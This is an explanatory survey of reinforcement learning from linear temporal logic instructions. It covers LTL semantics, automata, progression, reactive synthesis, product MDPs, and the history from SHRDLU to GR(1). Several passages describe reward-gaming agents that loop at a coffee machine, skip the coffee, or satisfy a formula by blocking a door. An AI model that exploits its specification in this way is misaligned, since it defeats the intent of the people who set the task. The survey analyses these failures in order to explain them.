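# Learning to act on temporally extended human instructions

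## What a temporally extended instruction is, and why a reward for each step can miss it

A temporally extended instruction is one whose fulfilment depends on a sequence of events over time rather than on a single state. An example is "Fetch the coffee, then go to the office, and never enter the lab". One look at a robot is enough to check whether it has obeyed "Be in the office", but an observer who first sees it there cannot tell whether it fetched the coffee beforehand and stayed out of the lab. Many ordinary requests are temporally extended, including household chores, delivery rounds, standing duties such as checking a mailroom, and rules like "stay out of the kitchen until the floor is dry".

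Much of the research on agents that carry out such instructions belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. Researchers often write the instructions in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language that adds operators such as "next", "until", "eventually" and "always" to propositional logic. Computer scientists first developed LTL to verify programs that respond continually to their surroundings. *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as a language for teaching an agent many tasks, and illustrated the difficulty with a robot that does laundry. The robot's surroundings provide no reward for picking up dirty socks, so somebody has to supply one. The robot must also know what to remember, because the usual learning algorithms assume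 that the reward depends only on the present situation.

### The agent, its reward and its policy

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function and a discount factor. At each step t, the agent observes the state sₜ and takes an action aₜ. The environment then moves to a new state sₜ₊₁, and the agent receives a numerical reward rₜ = r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). In reinforcement learning, the agent starts without knowing the transition probabilities and has to learn what its actions do by exploring.

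A policy is a rule that tells the agent which action to take, given what it observes or remembers. A memoryless policy, as Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, define it, looks only at the current state. It may be random, in which case it assigns a probability to each action. The agent's aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum

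r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 1 if it comes at once, 0.9 if it comes a step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. Discounting makes early success more profitable than late success, and it keeps the sum finite when a run never ends.

The reward in this model is Markovian, meaning it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. A reward that also depends on earlier states and actions is non-Markovian.

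Reward functions are awkward to write even for simple tasks. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the difficulty to conflating two jobs: stating what the agent should accomplish and giving it useful hints along the way. In the paper's example, the designer of a warehouse robot that carries boxes must decide when to give a reward, how heavily to penalize a collision relative to the reward for a delivery, and how finely to reward partial progress. Each of these choices can change what the robot learns to do. A logical formula states only the task: eventually reach the target, and always avoid the obstacles.

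### Propositions, labels and traces

A formula's vocabulary consists of atomic propositions, which are basic statements about the environment that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot holds coffee" or "the robot is in the lab". The labelling function maps each state to the set of propositions that are true in it. Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, compare it to a collection of event detectors that fire when their propositions hold. In some versions, the labelling function also depends on the action or the next state. Whoever gives the instruction needs to know the vocabulary but can ignore the camera images or joint angles that the agent observes.

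As the agent moves, the labelling function produces a trace, the sequence of sets of true propositions. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, work through a run in OfficeWorld, a test environment with 12 by 9 cells, a coffee machine, an office and several other marked places. The agent starts one cell to the right of the coffee machine, steps onto the machine's cell, steps back, and then walks down two cells into the office. The trace of this run is

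{ }, {coffee}, { }, { }, {office}.

The labels omit the grid coordinates and everything else the vocabulary has no word for. If no proposition stands for spilled coffee, no formula can forbid spilling it. Parac and colleagues therefore require the labels to preserve enough of the history to determine the reward. Most methods also assume that the detectors never make mistakes, which is rarely true of real sensors.

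### The syntax and meaning of LTL

LTL builds formulas from propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and two temporal operators, next (X) and until (U). The grammar fits on one line:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

Here p is any atomic proposition, and each of the listed combinations of formulas is again a formula. "Or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) follow from ¬ and ∧ as in ordinary logic. A formula is true or false at a given step of an endless trace σ₀, σ₁, σ₂, …, where σᵢ is the set of propositions true at step i:

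- p holds at step i if p belongs to σᵢ.
- ¬φ holds at step i if φ does not hold there, and φ ∧ ψ holds if both φ and ψ do.
- X φ holds at step i if φ holds at step i + 1.
- φ U ψ holds at step i if ψ holds at some step j, no earlier than i, and φ holds at every step from i up to the one before j.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. F φ ("eventually φ") abbreviates true U φ and means that φ holds now or at some later step. G φ ("always φ") abbreviates ¬F¬φ and means that φ holds now and at every later step. Some authors write ○, ◊ and □ for X, F and G.

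*Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic*, a set of lecture slides by Alechina and Logan, illustrates "next" and "always" with an airport rule, G((¬passport ∨ ¬ticket) → X ¬board_flight). Whenever a traveller lacks a passport or a ticket, they do not board at the next moment. The kitchen rule above can be written with "until" as ¬kitchen U floor_dry.

A handful of patterns cover much of what people ask of robots.

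| Pattern | Everyday instruction | Formula | What a finite stretch of the trace can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | "Fetch coffee, then go to the office." | F(coffee ∧ F office) | That the agent has done it |
| Choice | "Bring me coffee or tea." | F coffee ∨ F tea | That the agent has done it |
| Any order | "Open the window and switch on the fan." | F window_open ∧ F fan_on | That the agent has done it |
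| Prohibition | "Never enter the lab." | G ¬lab | That the agent has broken it |
| Endless repetition | "Keep checking the mailroom." | G F mailroom | Nothing |

The last column matters for learning because a training run has to end. Once the trace shows the coffee and then the office, the instruction is satisfied whatever happens later, so a program can reward the agent immediately. Toro Icarte and colleagues use only formulas of this kind, which logicians call co-safe. A prohibition is violated for good by one step into the lab, but staying out for any finite number of steps doesn't prove that the agent will never enter. G F mailroom requires that at every step a visit to the mailroom is still to come. No finite trace can settle it, because an agent that has visited a thousand times may stop, and one that has never visited may start. A bounded prohibition avoids the problem. For example,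 ¬lab U delivered requires the agent to stay out of the lab until the delivery, so a program can tell at the delivery whether the agent has complied.

The formulas are exact, which does not make them easy to get right. Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, collected 245 mission requirements from the robotics literature and distilled them into a catalogue of 22 patterns with a formula for each. They warn of a common slip with the sequence pattern. F(kitchen ∧ F office) looks like a translation of "visit the kitchen and the office in order", yet a robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again satisfies it. If the office must not come first, the formula needs an extra clause:

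F(kitchen ∧ F office) ∧ (¬office U kitchen).

A robot that finds a coffee machine inside the office also satisfies F(coffee ∧ F office) in a single step, because F counts the present step. Replacing F office with X F office requires the robot to be in the office at a later step.

Patterns also combine and nest. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, render "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2" as F street_5 ∧ G ¬parking_lot_2. Another of their instructions applies each time the robot is at street 5: from then on it must keep away from parking lot 2 "until you reach house 4". They translate it as

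G(street_5 → (¬parking_lot_2 U house_4)).

By the definition of U, this formula requires the robot to reach house 4 at some point after every visit to street 5. The English sentence could also mean that the robot need not ever reach house 4, as long as it stays out of the parking lot. LTL has a variant of U called "weak until" for that reading, and someone has to choose between the two operators.

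### An automaton for a two-step errand

A program can check a formula against a trace without storing the whole trace. For "fetch coffee, then go to the office", it only has to track how much of the errand is done. A finite automaton records this progress in its current state, which is one of finitely many. It reads the trace one label at a time and updates its state after each label.

| Current state | Label read | Next state |
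|---|---|---|
| q₀, no coffee yet | coffee, without office | q₁ |
| q₀, no coffee yet | coffee and office together | q₂ |
| q₀, no coffee yet | anything else | q₀ |
| q₁, coffee fetched | office | q₂ |
| q₁, coffee fetched | anything else | q₁ |
| q₂, errand done | anything | q₂ |

On the OfficeWorld trace, the automaton stays in q₀ for the empty label, moves to q₁ at the coffee machine, stays there for two empty labels and reaches q₂ at the office. If the robot enters the office without coffee, the automaton stays in q₀ and the errand remains unfinished. Forbidding the lab until the errand is finished requires a fourth state for failure. The automaton enters this state if it reads "lab" in q₀ or q₁, and never leaves it.

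An endless duty has no state that means "done", so researchers use a Büchi automaton, which reads endless traces and accepts a trace if some run on it visits an accepting state infinitely often. In the mailroom example, the automaton enters its accepting state each time the robot is in the mailroom, so it accepts the trace if the robot is there infinitely often.

### A corridor that defeats every reward on position

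In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of three cells. The left cell, C, has a coffee machine, the middle cell, M, is where the agent starts, and the right cell, O, is the office. From M the agent can go left or right, and from C it can only go back to M. The task is to visit C and then O, so the intended trip takes three steps (left, right, right). An agent that enters O first fails, because the episode ends as soon as it enters O.

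Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for entering C and R for entering O, with a discount factor of 0.9, and looks for a good value of R. There are three plans to compare.

- **The loop.** The agent goes back and forth between M and C for ever and collects 1 on every second step. Its return is 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26.
- **The direct walk.** The agent goes straight to the office and collects R.
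- **The intended trip.** The agent collects 1 at C, nothing on the way back to M, and then R after two steps of delay, for a return of 1 + 0.81R.

The trip earns more than the loop only if 1 + 0.81R is more than 5.26, which requires R to be above 5.26, and more than the direct walk only if 1 + 0.81R is more than R, which requires R to be below 5.26, so no value of R makes the trip the single best plan. With R = 4, the loop earns 5.26, the trip 4.24 and the direct walk 4, so the agent keeps going back and forth to the coffee machine and never delivers. With R = 7, the direct walk earns 7, the trip 6.67 and the loop 5.26, so the agent goes straight to its destination without the coffee. At exactly R = 1/0.19, all three plans earn the same, and the agent has no reason to prefer the one its designer wanted.

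Other payments fare no better. Let a be the reward for the move from M to C, b the reward for the move back, and c the reward for the move into the office; any of them may be negative. One round to the coffee machine and back is worth a + γb. The loop repeats it for ever and is worth L = (a + γb)/(1 − γ²). The direct walk is worth c. The trip is worth

a + γb + γ²c = (1 − γ²)L + γ²c,

which is a weighted average of the loop and the direct walk. An average cannot exceed both of the numbers it averages, so the trip is never the sole best plan, whatever a, b and c are. Extra actions, such as standing still, would only add more rivals.

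The underlying reason has little to do with the arithmetic. The trip passes through M twice and requires opposite actions there, left on the first visit and right on the second. But if the reward depends on position alone, and the run has no deadline, the agent faces the same future on both visits: the same cells, the same payments, the same discounting from that moment on. If left is optimal at M on the first visit and right is optimal at M on the second, then both are optimal whenever the agent stands at M, and going right at once is equally good. An agent that goes right at once has skipped the coffee. (A fixed limit of three steps would change the result, and for R between 1 and 5.26 the trip would win. The agent would then have to act on the number of steps left, however, and a clock is a form of memory.)

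Jothimurugan and colleagues make the same argument about a journey from a place s to a place t and back. The right reward for a step depends on whether the agent is on its way to t or back to s, but a reward based only on the current state and action cannot take this into account.

Such loops can also occur outside the corridor. Alechina and Logan mention that an agent may learn to cycle without reaching its goal when the rewards for steps towards the goal are too high. A natural response is to reward the agent only for arriving at the office, which in the corridor means setting a = b = 0. This removes the loop, but the agent then earns c for walking directly to the office and only 0.81c for making the trip with the coffee, so it is rewarded for leaving out the coffee.

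### Chance and memory

An agent without memory can still succeed in the corridor some of the time by choosing its direction at random. Suppose that each time it is at M, it goes left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. It succeeds if its first move is to the left, since it then has the coffee and will eventually turn right. Its satisfaction probability, the probability that a run of the policy fulfils the formula, is therefore 90%. On average it makes nine round trips to the coffee machine, at two steps each, before the single step into the office, for a total of 19 steps. If it goes left with probability 0.99, the success rate rises to 99% and the average length to 199 steps. If it always goes left, it never reaches the office and the success rate drops to zero. There is therefore no best memoryless policy for this errand, because any probability of going left that is below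 1 can be raised further, which increases both the success rate and the average length.

The agent can solve this problem by remembering one bit, which is set once it has fetched the coffee. At M, it goes left if the bit is not set and right if it is. This policy succeeds every time, in three steps. The reward is equally simple, with 1 for entering O with the bit set and 0 for everything else. Under this reward, the intended trip is the only best plan, with a return of 0.81. Making an extra round before delivery lowers the return to 0.66, and both the loop and the direct walk earn 0.

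The bit is the state of the automaton above, where q₀ means no coffee yet and q₁ means coffee fetched. The method used in the corridor works in general for tasks that an automaton can track. As Parac and colleagues explain, the reward becomes Markovian over the combined space of environment states and automaton states, so standard learning algorithms apply again. Enlarging the state like this is an old idea. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) illustrates it with a robot that should bring coffee only after a "bring-coffee" command, and calls the enlarged model an extended MDP. *Reward Machines*, a 2020 paper on automata that give the agent a memory of the task and reward it accordingly, includes a machine that gives a reward of one for delivering coffee without breaking the decorations.

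Whether a reward is Markovian depends on what the state contains. In the corridor example, an ordinary Markov reward would work if the state recorded whether the robot is holding coffee. But someone has to foresee what the state should contain, and each instruction requires a different record. A robot cook that may serve food only after washing its hands, for example, must track whether they have stayed clean since. In *DeepDFA* (2026), the agent navigates by images that show the item it is standing on now but not the items it has visited before. An agent that has to follow many different instructions cannot have a ready-made variable for each of them. An automaton derived from the instruction itself provides the right record, so nobody has to guess it beforehand.

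An agent that lacks the record may fail in a way that doesn't reveal the cause. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes an agent that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it. If the state does not show outstanding requests, the agent may learn never to make coffee or always to make it, depending on how often people ask and how much effort making it takes. Either habit is a reasonable response to the rewards the agent experiences.

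Researchers call a reward "single-step" when it can depend only on one state, one action and the state that follows. The agent still maximises the sum of these rewards over many steps, so it can plan ahead. It will cross a whole building for a reward at the far end, and in the corridor it will move from C back to M, which earns no reward, for the sake of what comes after. Even an agent with perfect foresight can get the errand wrong, because no reward based on position gives the errand the highest sum. Between 2021 and 2024 theorists proved general results of this kind, about what Markov rewards cannot express and what agents cannot learn.

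### Where intent can be lost

A person who wants coffee in the office conveys that wish to the agent only indirectly. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes three specifications: the ideal specification, which matches what the designer wants; the design specification, which the designer builds into the system; and the revealed specification, which is the observed behaviour. For temporally extended instructions, the design specification has two parts, a written instruction and a reward, so intent can be lost at three steps.

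1. **From what a person means to what is written down.** Menghi and colleagues point out that "the robot shall visit the kitchen and the office" may or may not imply an order. A formula fixes one reading, and it may be the wrong one. It is also silent about whatever the person took for granted, such as that the coffee should still be in the cup.
2. **From what is written down to the reward.** In the corridor the formula F(C ∧ F O) is a faithful account of the errand, and every reward on position alone fails to single out the behaviour that satisfies it.
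3. **From the reward to what the agent learns to do.** A reward that pays only for the finished errand may have the right optimum and still teach the agent nothing, if the agent never stumbles on the whole sequence while it explores. Training may also produce a policy that earns the reward in the situations it has met and does something else in a new one.

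## Before 2010: instructions as logical formulas for planners and robots

In November 1958, at a symposium in Teddington, England, the computer scientist John McCarthy presented a plan for a program called the advice taker. McCarthy and Minsky described it in a progress report at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as a system for instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences. A person would state facts in a formal language, and the program would deduce conclusions from them and carry out any that were imperatives. In McCarthy's example, a man sitting at his desk has to get to the airport. From premises such as at(I, desk), the program was supposed to deduce do(go(desk, car, walking)), the first step of the trip.

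The logician Bar-Hillel, in *Discussion of the Paper*, objected that the example left out time. Whether the man should walk to his car depends on when he is at his desk, when he has to be at the airport, how far away it is and how fast the car goes. Bar-Hillel also doubted that any program could pick the relevant premises out of the millions of facts it would have to store. McCarthy replied that he meant the example as an aid to thinking about the reasoning involved, not as a practical problem, and that the conceptual difficulties already arose in a case this simple. The goal in his example is a single state, being at the airport, so the example did not raise the question of how to state a goal about the order of events.

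### SHRDLU and its table of blocks

SHRDLU, a program that took orders in typed English, avoided the problem of relevance because it had very few facts to choose from. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) describes its world as a simulated table with blocks, pyramids, a box and a robot hand. The hand had three elementary actions, which were to move to a position, grasp and let go, and everything else it did was a plan made of these.

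Suppose the hand is holding one block and the user asks for another, which has a pyramid on top. SHRDLU starts with the goal of grasping the second block and derives subgoals from it. It first has to put down the block it is holding, which requires finding a free spot on the table. It then has to clear the top of the second block, which requires grasping the pyramid and finding a place for that too. SHRDLU worked out the entire plan before the hand moved. If a block it planned to set aside would be in the way later, it backed up and tried another spot. Users could also define new words. One user defined a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and SHRDLU built a steeple when the user then typed "build one".

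SHRDLU handled the order of past events well. It kept a clock that started at 0 and advanced by one with every motion, and for each major action it stored the start time, the end time and the goal the action served. It could therefore answer whether it had touched any pyramid before putting the green one on the little cube. But Winograd covered only past and present events, not future, possible or conditional ones. The program could not represent "from now on, never put anything on the red cube". It treated two commands joined by "and" as separate sentences, so it planned the first without taking the second into account. It also misunderstood compound commands that do not split into separate actions, such as a request to build a stack and use three cubes in it.

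SHRDLU's world had to be small because Winograd programmed each piece of its understanding by hand. He pointed to the failure of early machine translation, where a system could not tell "delivered by the next visitor" from "delivered by the next day" without knowing that visitors carry messages and days don't. He wrote such knowledge into SHRDLU for a vocabulary of about 200 words, and gave the program the size, shape, colour and location of every object. With this complete model, SHRDLU could often interpret a sentence by checking which reading made sense on the table. When it couldn't, it asked the user, for example, whether "on top of" meant directly on the surface or anywhere above. Winograd (1974), in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, remarked that the programs of this generation handled more of language than their predecessors by restricting their subject matter to a very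 narrow domain.

### Temporal logic for programs that never stop

The language that researchers now use for temporally extended instructions came from program verification. In *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977), Amir Pnueli studied programs that run indefinitely, such as operating systems. One can define correctness for a program that stops by comparing its output with its input, but an operating system has no final output. Its users care that every request for the printer eventually succeeds and that two jobs never print at once. Pnueli adapted logics of tense that philosophers had already developed to state such properties. The first property becomes G(request → F granted), where G means "always" and F means "eventually".

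Proving such formulas by hand is laborious. In *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification* (1986), Moshe Vardi and Pierre Wolper reduced the task to searching a finite graph. Their method also applies to robots. For example, an engineer can use it to check whether a patrol robot's control program can ever violate the formula G F mailroom.

1. Negate the formula. The robot fails if from some point on it never visits the mailroom again, which is F G ¬mailroom.
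2. Build a Büchi automaton for the negation. Two states are enough. The automaton waits in the first, and at some step it guesses that the last visit is over and moves to the second, which is accepting. It can stay there only as long as the label "mailroom" does not appear.
3. Combine the robot with the automaton. Each node of the combined graph is a pair, consisting of a state of the robot and its program and a state of the automaton.
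4. Search for an accepting node that can be reached from the start and from which a path leads back to the same node.

If the search finds such a node, the path to it and the loop back to it form an endless run in which the robot neglects the mailroom. If it finds none, every possible run fulfils the duty. The search always ends because the graph is finite, although the automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula.

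The same procedure can produce a plan. An engineer who wants a robot to satisfy a formula asks the program to verify that no run satisfies it. If some run does satisfy the formula, the program returns one as a counterexample, and the robot can follow it. Georgios Fainekos, Hadas Kress-Gazit and George Pappas used verification software this way in *Temporal Logic Motion Planning for Mobile Robots* (2005). They divided the floor into small cells, obtained a sequence of cells from the software, and used continuous controllers to drive the robot from each cell into the next. Such a plan is a fixed route, so it can fail if the surroundings change.

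### Goals that a planner rewrites as it goes

Planning researchers had meanwhile been working with goals of a simpler kind. A classical planner receives a list of actions, with the conditions under which each is possible and the effects it has, and looks for a sequence that ends in a desired state. Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza, in *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals* (1996), let the goal be a temporal formula about the whole sequence. Their planner searches forwards from the starting state, so it needs a way to judge an unfinished plan. For this they used progression, which rewrites the formula after each step into a formula about what remains to be done. (Later authors usually cite their longer article of 2000 for it, as do Brindise, Langbort and Ornik (2026), in *Live LTL Progress Tracking*.)

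Write prog(σ, φ) for the result of progressing the formula φ through the current label σ. In the form in which Vaezipoor and colleagues state them, the rules are:

- prog(σ, p) is true if p belongs to σ, and false if it does not.
- prog(σ, ¬φ) = ¬prog(σ, φ).
- prog(σ, φ ∧ ψ) = prog(σ, φ) ∧ prog(σ, ψ).
- prog(σ, X φ) = φ.
- prog(σ, φ U ψ) = prog(σ, ψ) ∨ (prog(σ, φ) ∧ (φ U ψ)).

Under the rule for "until", φ U ψ holds if either ψ holds at the current step, or φ holds at the current step and φ U ψ holds at the next. For example, ¬lab U delivered forbids the lab until the delivery. If the label is empty, the first half of the rule gives false and the second gives true ∧ (¬lab U delivered), so the formula stays the same. If the label is {lab}, both halves are false and the instruction has failed. If it is {delivered}, the first half is true and the prohibition lapses.

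Since F φ stands for true U φ, the rule for "eventually" is prog(σ, F φ) = prog(σ, φ) ∨ F φ. This is enough to follow the instruction "eventually red, and after that eventually green", written F(red ∧ F green), as an agent walks over coloured squares.

| Label read | Result of the rules | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| { } | (false ∧ F green) ∨ F(red ∧ F green) | F(red ∧ F green) |
| {green} | (false ∧ true) ∨ F(red ∧ F green) | F(red ∧ F green) |
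| {red} | (true ∧ F green) ∨ F(red ∧ F green) | F green |
| { } | false ∨ F green | F green |
| {green} | true ∨ F green | true |

The green square in the second row changes nothing, because it comes too early. In the third row the rules leave two alternatives, F green and the original instruction. Any run that satisfies the original also satisfies F green, so the program can drop the original. Without this simplification, the formula would keep useless alternatives and might keep growing. In the stricter version F(red ∧ X F green), the rule for X turns X F green into F green without checking the current label for green, so a square that is both colours does not complete the instruction.

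Progression preserves meaning, in that an infinite trace satisfies φ if and only if the trace without its first label satisfies the progressed formula. A planner can therefore store the progressed formula with each state it reaches, and it no longer needs the earlier states to check φ. It abandons a partial plan as soon as the formula becomes false. Bacchus and Kabanza also used progression in their planner TLPlan, where a person supplies temporal formulas as advice about the search, and these formulas do roughly what McCarthy had hoped advice would do. In the blocks world, for example, a rule can forbid taking apart a tower that already matches the goal, and the planner then discards every plan that breaks the rule.

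The method's rules limit it in several ways. G F mailroom progresses to itself at every step (after simplification), so it never becomes true or false, and a planner has to look for a loop to satisfy it. A contradictory instruction such as F red ∧ G ¬red also stays unchanged until the agent steps on red, because progression doesn't involve checking whether what remains is possible. Progression can also produce many different formulas. If ten errands may be done in any order, the errands that remain can be any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets. Brindise and colleagues also object that progression compresses everything into one running list of requirements, which obscures how the agent met them. For instance, once an agent has collected two required keys, the formula is true whichever it collected first. This matters little for finding a plan, but it does for comparing solutions. By 2018, researchers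 had also begun to use progression for agents that learn. Toro Icarte and colleagues, for example, used it to identify the subtasks of an instruction.

### Rewards for what has already happened

A planner of this kind treats a goal as either fulfilled or not. Decision-theoretic planning instead computes the policy with the highest expected return in an MDP whose transition probabilities and rewards are known. Bacchus, Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove brought temporal formulas into this setting in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996). They attached each reward to a formula about the past, and the agent receives the reward at every step where the formula is true. Using the past is convenient because the history up to any step already determines whether the agent receives the reward.

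The past has its own operators. "Previously φ" holds if φ held one step ago, and φ S ψ ("φ since ψ") holds if ψ held at some step up to now and φ has held at every step after it. It obeys a rule that mirrors the one for "until":

φ S ψ holds now if ψ holds now, or if φ holds now and φ S ψ held one step ago.

To evaluate "since", an agent therefore has to remember only one bit, the value it had at the previous step. Take a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only when somebody has asked for it. An order is outstanding if ¬delivered S requested held at the previous step, so the reward formula is

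delivered ∧ previously(¬delivered S requested).

The bit becomes 1 when a request arrives and returns to 0 when the robot delivers, unless a new request arrives at the same step. The robot earns nothing for delivering a second cup without a second request. Two requests before a delivery count as one, which whoever wrote the formula may not have intended.

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove added such bits to the state. The enlarged MDP has a Markovian reward, and its optimal policies correspond to optimal policies with memory for the original problem. The "coffee fetched" bit in the corridor enlarged the state in the same way, but here the planner derives the bits from the formula automatically.

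Each added bit of memory can double the number of states. OfficeWorld has 108 cells, so ten independent bits give up to 108 × 1,024 = 110,592 combinations of cell and memory, and a standard algorithm computes a value for each one the agent can reach. The method's inventors therefore looked for small enlargements of the state space, which separate two histories only where the difference can affect a later reward. *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (1997) keeps the added bits as separate variables, so that a planner can reason about whole groups of states at once. This helps when most bits are irrelevant to most decisions, but it cannot remove the exponential worst case. Brindise and colleagues still name state-space explosion as the risk of storing past events in the state.

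Sylvie Thiébaux and colleagues, in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2006), returned to formulas about the future so that they could use progression. They added a symbol, $, which means "the agent receives the reward now". Under the formula ¬coffee U (coffee ∧ $), the agent is rewarded only for the first coffee. At each step, the planner first progresses the formula assuming it gives no reward. If the result is false, withholding the reward would violate the formula, so the planner gives it. In this example, an empty label leaves the formula unchanged and the agent gets nothing, while the label {coffee} would make the formula false, so the agent gets the reward.

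The advantage is that the planner builds the enlarged model while it searches and can leave out the parts it never reaches. Thiébaux and colleagues implemented this method and the older ones in a single program, compared them, and identified features of a problem that affect how well each performs. In their notation, a small change of wording can lose a reward. The agent is never paid under F(coffee ∧ $), for example, even though the formula looks like a natural way to promise a payment for coffee. The planner's rule grants a payment only when withholding it would make the formula false, and here the payment can always come later. They had to restrict the language to formulas for which the rule gives sensible results.

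### Controllers for surroundings that change

A robot in a building must respond to doors, people and requests that it does not control, often without knowing how likely each event is. Reactive synthesis treats this as a game between the robot and its environment. At each step the environment determines what the sensors report, and the robot chooses its response. The aim is to construct a controller that satisfies the formula whatever the environment does, or to prove that none exists.

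This is a much harder problem than verification. Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (1989) that for LTL in general the worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For comparison, 2 to the power 2ⁿ is 65,536 for n = 4 and more than four billion for n = 5. One exponential comes from translating the formula into a Büchi automaton, and the other from the guesses such an automaton may make. In the patrol example, the automaton guessed that the last visit to the mailroom was over, which is harmless when a program searches all possible runs. A controller has to act before later events have happened, so the usual construction replaces the automaton with one that never guesses, which can be exponentially larger again. Even when the surroundings are random rather than hostile, Brindise and colleagues call the construction of automata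 computationally intensive, and find that practical examples are typically simple tasks such as reaching one place while avoiding another.

Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar, in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (2006), made synthesis affordable by restricting the form of the instruction. Their fragment, GR(1) ("generalized reactivity of rank 1"), consists of formulas of the shape

(A₀ ∧ G A₁ ∧ G F a₁ ∧ … ∧ G F aₘ) → (B₀ ∧ G B₁ ∧ G F b₁ ∧ … ∧ G F bₙ).

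The left side of the formula gives the designer's assumptions about the surroundings, and the right side gives what the robot must guarantee. Each side has a condition on the start (A₀, B₀), a rule for every step (A₁, B₁), and a list of things that must happen again and again. The time needed grows with the cube of the number of states. That is a large improvement, but each state is a combination of true and false propositions, so 20 propositions already allow about a million states.

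Many everyday instructions fit this shape after some rewriting. "Fetch coffee, then go to the office" does not fit directly, because it nests one "eventually" inside another. The designer can add a proposition for "coffee fetched" and a rule, applied at every step, that turns it on at the coffee machine and keeps it on. The guarantee can then be written using only the office and this proposition. The proposition is the same bit as before, but here a person has to add it or use a translator that does.

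Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas applied GR(1) to robots in *Where's Waldo?* (2007) and *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (2009). In a typical task, a robot searches certain rooms for a person and stays where it finds him. Synthesis produces an automaton that selects the next room or action based on sensor readings, and continuous controllers carry out each move between neighbouring regions. Unlike the fixed route of 2005, this plan includes a response to every reading that the assumptions permit.

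The guarantee holds only under those assumptions. If the surroundings violate them, the automaton may have no valid response. The formula also has a loophole, since an implication is true whenever its left side is false. Suppose the designer assumes that a door opens again and again, and requires the robot to visit the mailroom behind it again and again. If the robot can block the door for ever, a controller that does so satisfies the formula without delivering any mail. The designer meant the assumption to describe the building, but the formula lets the robot make it false.

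### The model and the expert

All of these methods start from a model of what actions do. SHRDLU had its complete table, and the planners and robots had lists of possible transitions, in some cases with probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Yu, Ye and Zhuo, 2023) describes the languages people use to write such models so that planners can generate action sequences from them. A robot that does not know how slippery the floor is, or where a corridor leads, cannot construct the combined graph that verification and synthesis need. It can still track its progress on the instruction, because progression and the memory bits need only the formula and the labels, and this made the formulas usable for agents that learn by trial and error.

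The planner also needed someone who could write the formula. It solved the problem as written, even if the formula had a misplaced "eventually" or an assumption that the robot could make false. *Translating Structured English to Robot Controllers* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2008) was meant to make the writing easier by converting sentences from a restricted grammar into GR(1) formulas. Users no longer needed the symbols, but they still had to phrase each request in a permitted pattern and state their assumptions about the surroundings.

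## 2014 to 2020: turning formulas into rewards for agents that learn

Given the transition probabilities of an MDP, a program can compute the policy most likely to satisfy a formula. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) explains that the program combines the MDP with an automaton for the formula and searches the combined graph for regions where the agent can stay forever while the automaton keeps accepting. It then computes which policy is most likely to reach such a region.

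An agent that learns by trial and error has no graph to search. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) studies a problem in which the agent does not even know which transitions are possible. It can choose an action, observe the next state and its label, and start again when the episode ends. It could count transitions, estimate their probabilities and plan with the estimates, but storing such a model takes so much memory that the approach is limited to small state spaces. With a model-free method, the agent avoids this by learning which actions lead to reward without estimating the probabilities.

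A common model-free algorithm is Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for each state and action, which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, it moves the entry towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′, and α, a number between 0 and 1, determines how far one experience moves the estimate. Q-learning maximises whatever rewards it receives and doesn't use the formula, so the designer must choose rewards that make the policy with the highest return also the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

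### Pairing the environment with an automaton

Most attempts share one construction, which extends the "coffee fetched" bit of the corridor example to other formulas.

1. A program translates the formula into an automaton.
2. It pairs each environment state s with each automaton state q. The pairs (s, q) are the states of a new MDP, called the product.
3. When the agent takes action a in (s, q), the environment moves to s′ with its usual probability. The automaton reads the label L(s) and moves to δ(q, L(s)), where δ is its transition table.
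4. The agent receives a reward when the automaton makes an accepting transition, and an ordinary learning algorithm finds out which action to take in each pair.

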